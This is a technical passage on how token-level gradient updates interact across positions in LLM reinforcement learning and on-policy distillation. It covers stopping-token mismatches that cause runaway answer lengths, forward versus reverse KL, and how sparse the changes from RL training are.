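Training can also fail in ways that have little to do with lost alternatives. When Yu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with Clip-Cov, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps. Its responses grew until they reached the length limit, and the share containing a final answer in the required format dropped from 95.2% to 1.0%.

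## Why one-position arithmetic can fail in a real network

The logit formula assumes that training can change the logits at each position separately. A real network computes all of them from the same parameters, so a step on one token also changes probabilities at other positions in the same answer and in answers to other prompts. Ren and Sutherland tracked these effects between whole answers in DPO, and later experiments measured them between individual positions.

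### How one position changes another

Let h_i be the gradient of log p(u_i), the log-probability of the token sampled at position i, with respect to all the network's parameters. It is a list with one number per parameter. If A_j is the weight at position j, a plain gradient step on a batch changes the parameters by η Σ_j A_j h_j. To first order, the log-probability at position i then changes by

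Δlog p(u_i) = ηA_i‖h_i‖² + Σ_{j≠i} ηA_j⟨h_i, h_j⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The first term comes from position i itself and always has the same sign as that position's weight. Each term in the sum is the influence of another position j. If the inner product is positive, a reward at j raises the probability of the token at i, and a penalty at j lowers it.

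*ResRL* (2026) shows what the inner product measures at the network's output layer, where it splits into two factors:

⟨e_{u_i} − p_i, e_{u_j} − p_j⟩ × ⟨x_i, x_j⟩

Here p_i is the list of probabilities at position i, and x_i is the hidden state (called the hidden embedding in the discussion of DPO). Two positions therefore affect each other strongly when their hidden states are similar and their logit steps overlap. The network's earlier layers add further terms.

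Two positions with the same context have the same probabilities, so the first factor for sampled tokens c and u is S − p_u − p_c. This is the threshold formula τ − p_c, so the one-position arithmetic is a special case of the influence formula.

Suppose three positions have the same hidden state, a vector of length 1, and the same probabilities as the four-token example. The model samples A at one position and D at the other two, all with a weight of +1. Counting only the output layer, the A sample contributes 0.365η to the change in A's log-probability and each D sample contributes −0.185η. The total is −0.005η, so A becomes less likely despite its positive weight. In a real network, positions in quite different passages can affect each other this way if their hidden states are similar.

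### Testing the direction of each token

On-policy distillation is a convenient way to test these effects, because each token has its own weight. A student model writes an answer, and a teacher model supplies the weight for each sampled token u:

A = log π_T(u) − log π_S(u)

If the teacher gives the token a probability of 0.2 and the student gives it 0.4, the weight is −0.69. On average, the step at a position reduces KL(π_S ‖ π_T), the divergence from the student to the teacher, known as reverse KL.

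Zhang and colleagues, who derived the threshold formula for this method, checked whether the probabilities of sampled tokens moved in the direction of their weights. When an update included only one position, they did almost 100% of the time. Agreement fell as the update included more positions, and in full training batches it was only about 50%, the same as chance. Agreement was no better for tokens with large weights, or for particularly likely or unlikely tokens.

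After one plain gradient step, the sum of all the influences calculated with the formula closely matched the measured change at each position. The researchers also removed single positions from the update to measure their effects directly. For the strongest fifth of the influences, the predicted and measured effects had a correlation of 0.94 and the same sign in 92% of cases. The one-position prediction therefore failed because it left out the other positions, not because the steps were too large for a first-order approximation.

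Chance-level agreement doesn't mean that training has no direction. Multiplying each token's change by its weight and adding up the results over the batch gives

Σ_i A_i Δlog p(u_i) = η‖Σ_j A_j h_j‖²

Because this is never negative, a plain gradient step moves the batch as a whole in the intended direction, even if half the tokens move the wrong way.

The same problem occurs in GRPO. In *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on logic puzzles. Among tokens with a positive advantage and a probability above 0.75, slightly fewer than half became more likely after an update. Updating only tokens with probabilities below 0.25 changed the likely tokens' probabilities more than updating the likely tokens themselves did.

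The size of a token's gradient is roughly proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. A nearly certain token therefore has a small effect on its own probability, and the effect of unlikely tokens at other positions can easily outweigh it. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) found that the gradient from tokens with probabilities below 0.2 was about four times as long as the full gradient, while the gradient from tokens above 0.8 was half as long as the full gradient. The gradient from a subset of tokens can be longer than the full gradient because the contributions of different tokens partly cancel.

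Researchers disagree about what to do with these unlikely tokens. Yang and colleagues reduced their weights and updated them separately, before the likely ones. Together, the two changes improved a 3-billion-parameter model's puzzle performance by 46.2% over ordinary GRPO. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports better results from increasing the weights of unlikely tokens instead. It also reports that training worked substantially worse when sampling excluded the least likely tokens, which had a combined probability of about 5%. Unlikely tokens can disturb other positions and still provide information that training needs.

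Penalizing wrong answers can also hold down the probability of right ones, because they share parameters. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) describes "lazy likelihood displacement", in which right answers barely gain probability during GRPO, or even lose it. According to *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025), this effect grows when wrong answers are unlikely and the network represents them similarly to right ones. In the influence formula, these are cases where A_j is negative and the inner product is positive. Razin and colleagues found a similar displacement in DPO.

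### When the student and teacher end answers differently

A few positions can supply much of the influence in a batch. Zhang and colleagues took 200 positions from a batch and ranked them by their total influence on the others, ignoring signs. The student was Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the teacher was JustRL-1.5B. After 100 training steps, one end-of-text token accounted for 31.8% of the total. Its weight was −22.5, so the student's probability for the token was about six billion times the teacher's.

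That percentage comes from a single snapshot. At step 10 the end-of-text token accounted for only 2.8%, and at step 50 it was not among the top ten. The researchers had also made sure each sample included a position where an answer ended.

The large weight arises because some students and teachers use different tokens to end an answer. Qwen3 base models use an end-of-text token, while the versions trained for chat usually use an end-of-message token. The student receives a large penalty each time it ends an answer with its own token, but it almost never samples the teacher's token, so it gets no reward for using it. It gradually loses the ability to stop, and its answers become long and repetitive.

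Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) tracked these probabilities in *When EOS Tokens Disagree*, with Qwen3-4B as the teacher. At the ends of answers, the student's probability for its own stopping token fell from about 0.8 to nearly zero. Its probability for the teacher's stopping token was about 10⁻¹¹. Students from the Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families also stopped ending their answers. The Gemma student and teacher had the same list of permitted stopping tokens but preferred different ones.

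Allowing either token to end an answer during sampling hardly helped, because the student still didn't produce the teacher's token. Treating the two tokens as a single stopping action when calculating the weights greatly reduced the problem.

Zhang and colleagues tested the cause with Qwen3-8B as the teacher. In one control they treated the two stopping tokens as equivalent, and in another they kept the mismatch but excluded stopping tokens from the update.

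| | Ordinary training | Stopping tokens matched | Stopping tokens excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that reached the length limit | 95% | 25% | 25% |
| Average length of test answers, in tokens | 7,234 | 3,939 | 3,761 |
| Teacher's probability on tokens in both models' top 16 | 98.8% | 98.9% | about 99% |

The controls show that updates on stopping tokens caused the collapse, but not how much of it came from those tokens' influence on other positions. The direct penalty on stopping could be enough to produce very long answers.

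The last row shows why comparing the models' leading tokens misses the failure. The teacher often repeats itself when it continues text that has begun to repeat, so the two models agree closely at each position. But the teacher rarely repeats itself when it answers the original prompt.

A large penalty does not always cause such damage. In another experiment, the researchers penalised five ordinary tokens, such as "The" and "So", one at a time, by setting the teacher's log-probability for the token to −10 whenever the student sampled it. Each time, the student stopped using the penalised token, but accuracy fell only slightly because other tokens could take its place. By contrast, no other token that the student was likely to sample could end an answer.

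Mismatched stopping tokens do not explain every case of answers growing longer. Yang and colleagues also trained an early version of K2-Horizon-7B that already gave some probability to its teacher's stopping token. It learned to use that token, but later in training it stopped ending its answers, even when the weights treated the two stopping tokens as one action. The cause is unknown.

These failures are not mode collapse in the usual sense, because training suppresses the student's dominant token instead of reinforcing it.

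### Why the student barely learns the teacher's token

The one-position formula explains why the student does not simply learn the teacher's stopping token. With these weights as the rewards, the average policy-gradient step changes the logit of token b by

ηp_b(A_b − Ā)

If the student's probability p_b is 10⁻¹¹ and the weight A_b is 40 above the average Ā, the change is only 4 × 10⁻¹⁰η, because the student samples the token too rarely for even a weight this large to have much effect.

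Calculating the average exactly would remove the randomness of sampling but leave the small factor p_b. When Zhang and colleagues calculated reverse KL over 16 leading tokens instead of one sampled token, the student failed in the same way. On mathematics problems, its average answer length grew from about 1,200 to 4,100 tokens in 200 steps, and the share of answers reaching the length limit rose from 14% to 100%.

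Forward KL, or KL(π_T ‖ π_S), weights each token by the teacher's probability instead of the student's. Its logit step is

η(π_T − π_S)

This is the average cross-entropy step, with the teacher's probabilities in place of the data frequencies. If the teacher gives its stopping token a probability of 0.9, the student's logit for that token rises by about 0.9η, roughly two billion times as much as in the previous calculation.

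The researchers therefore switched to an approximate forward KL at positions where the student assigned too little probability to the teacher's most likely tokens. At each position, they took the smallest set of tokens that together had at least 90% of the teacher's probability. They switched if the student assigned this set less than 20% in total, or if more than 30% of the teacher's probability in the set was on tokens with over six times as much probability under the teacher as under the student. By the end of training, these rules selected 6.7% of positions for the smallest student.

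The table gives averages over four sets of competition problems, in percent. "Best of eight" is an estimate of pass@8.

| Student | Average accuracy, ordinary method | Average accuracy, with switching | Best of eight, ordinary method | Best of eight, with switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B base | 15.8 | 18.1 | 29.7 | 32.3 |
| 4B base | 25.0 | 27.5 | 39.4 | 43.6 |
| 8B base | 28.4 | 30.1 | 41.6 | 47.8 |
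| 1.7B after fine-tuning | 20.9 | 22.9 | 35.1 | 38.5 |
| 4B after fine-tuning | 50.8 | 52.2 | 67.2 | 69.5 |
| 8B after fine-tuning | 58.1 | 59.7 | 75.9 | 76.9 |

The fine-tuned students were first trained on answers in the teacher's format, so mismatched stopping tokens probably do not explain their gains. On programming problems, switching raised the base students' average accuracy by 2.9 to 3.4 points.

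The result depends on the choice of thresholds, however. With other values, the smallest base student averaged 15.6% to 16.9% accuracy, close to the ordinary method's 15.8%. Using forward KL at every position did no better than switching. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) cites matched mathematics experiments in which reverse KL scored an average of 2.45 points higher than forward KL, although some of those runs also had low entropy and much longer answers. Forward KL is therefore most clearly useful when the student rarely samples what it needs to learn.

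### Equally good tokens in a shared network

Shared parameters can also determine which of several equally good tokens remains likely. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, trained small transformers on artificial sequences and then rewarded them equally for choosing any token from the right class. Before the reward training, however, the model gave higher probabilities to different tokens within a class in different contexts.

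Without a KL penalty, training at first strengthened whichever token the model already favoured in each context. A shift shared by all contexts then outweighed these preferences, and the models ended up choosing the same token from each class regardless of context. Training only the output layer prevented the collapse, so it depended on changes to the shared internal layers. It also occurred with exact average gradients, which rules out sampling luck. With a KL penalty of β = 0.04 or more, the models kept their original preferences among equally good tokens.

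On a similar task without a KL penalty, Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters kept responding to context, but their existing preferences became much stronger. The logarithm of the probability ratio between equally good tokens grew ten to twenty times. A tenfold increase turns a preference of 1.67 to 1 into one of about 165 to 1. The one-position account predicts this concentration within each context. Li and colleagues do not know why the small transformers and the language models differed.

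Larger models can collapse across prompts too. *Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports distilled models that gave the same answer to many different questions, including one that answered "yes" to 105 of 106. Of 29 such models, 25 were Llama-3.1 models trained for one question-answering benchmark. These 25 were trained with several distillation methods, so the paper suggests the model and dataset mattered more than the method. None of the models trained with ordinary supervised fine-tuning failed this way.

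### How many positions training changes

Influence between positions could in principle change a model's predictions at every position. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) measured how far the changes spread by comparing Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained with reinforcement learning. One version used DAPO, and the other, SimpleRL, used GRPO with tighter limits on change. Each trained model answered 2024 AIME problems. The researchers then gave that text to both the trained model and the original, and compared their next-token probabilities at each position.

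| | DAPO | SimpleRL |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with almost no change | Over 83% | Over 98% |
| New top token was in the original top three | Over 80% | Over 90% |
| New top token originally had a probability below 0.01 | About 5% | Almost none |

The last two rows cover only positions where the probabilities changed substantially. The top token stayed the same at about 30% of these positions. Reinforcement learning therefore mostly changed the order of tokens that were already strong candidates. Raising DAPO's upper clipping limit let training promote unlikely tokens more often, which fits the earlier analysis of clipping.

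A supervised fine-tuned version of the same model changed at many more positions than the DAPO model did. It also promoted more tokens from outside the original top three, and more that had been very unlikely. This fits the one-position account of off-policy tokens, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of where the tokens came from, because the fine-tuned model learned from 42,000 examples over five epochs and the DAPO model trained on different problems.

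The few changes from reinforcement learning had large effects. As the original model wrote answers, the researchers replaced its tokens with the trained model's choices at positions where the two models differed most. For SimpleRL, replacing about 38 tokens per answer, or 3.9% of the total, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, the trained model's level. Conversely, replacing about 29 of the trained model's tokens per answer with the original model's choices removed the gain. DAPO improved the model more, and it took about 280 replacements per answer to reproduce its accuracy and 173 to remove the gain.

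### Which one-position predictions still hold

The size of a probability change still depends on the token's current probability, whatever position caused the change. If the logits change by Δz, the probability of token c changes to first order by

Δp_c = p_c(1 − p_c)(Δz_c − m_c)

where m_c is the average logit change of the other tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The factor p_c(1 − p_c) is small for both very unlikely and nearly certain tokens. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern in real training. Changes were largest for tokens with intermediate probabilities, and they varied with p(1 − p) even among tokens with similar weights. Sampled and unsampled tokens with similar probabilities also changed by similar amounts.

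This helps explain how so many positions can stay almost unchanged while individual tokens often move in the wrong direction. At most of the stable positions in *Sparse but Critical*, the model was already confident, so even a sizeable logit change would barely alter its probabilities. DAPO still overturned some confident predictions, so confidence makes change less likely but does not prevent it.

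The predicted direction is much less reliable, because the threshold τ accounts only for a position's own update, and the rest of the batch can reverse that update's effect on the unsampled tokens. If the same context recurs, the effects of its own updates can accumulate while those from unrelated positions partly cancel. They don't cancel when many positions change the shared parameters in the same way, as in the small transformers that produced the same token in every context.
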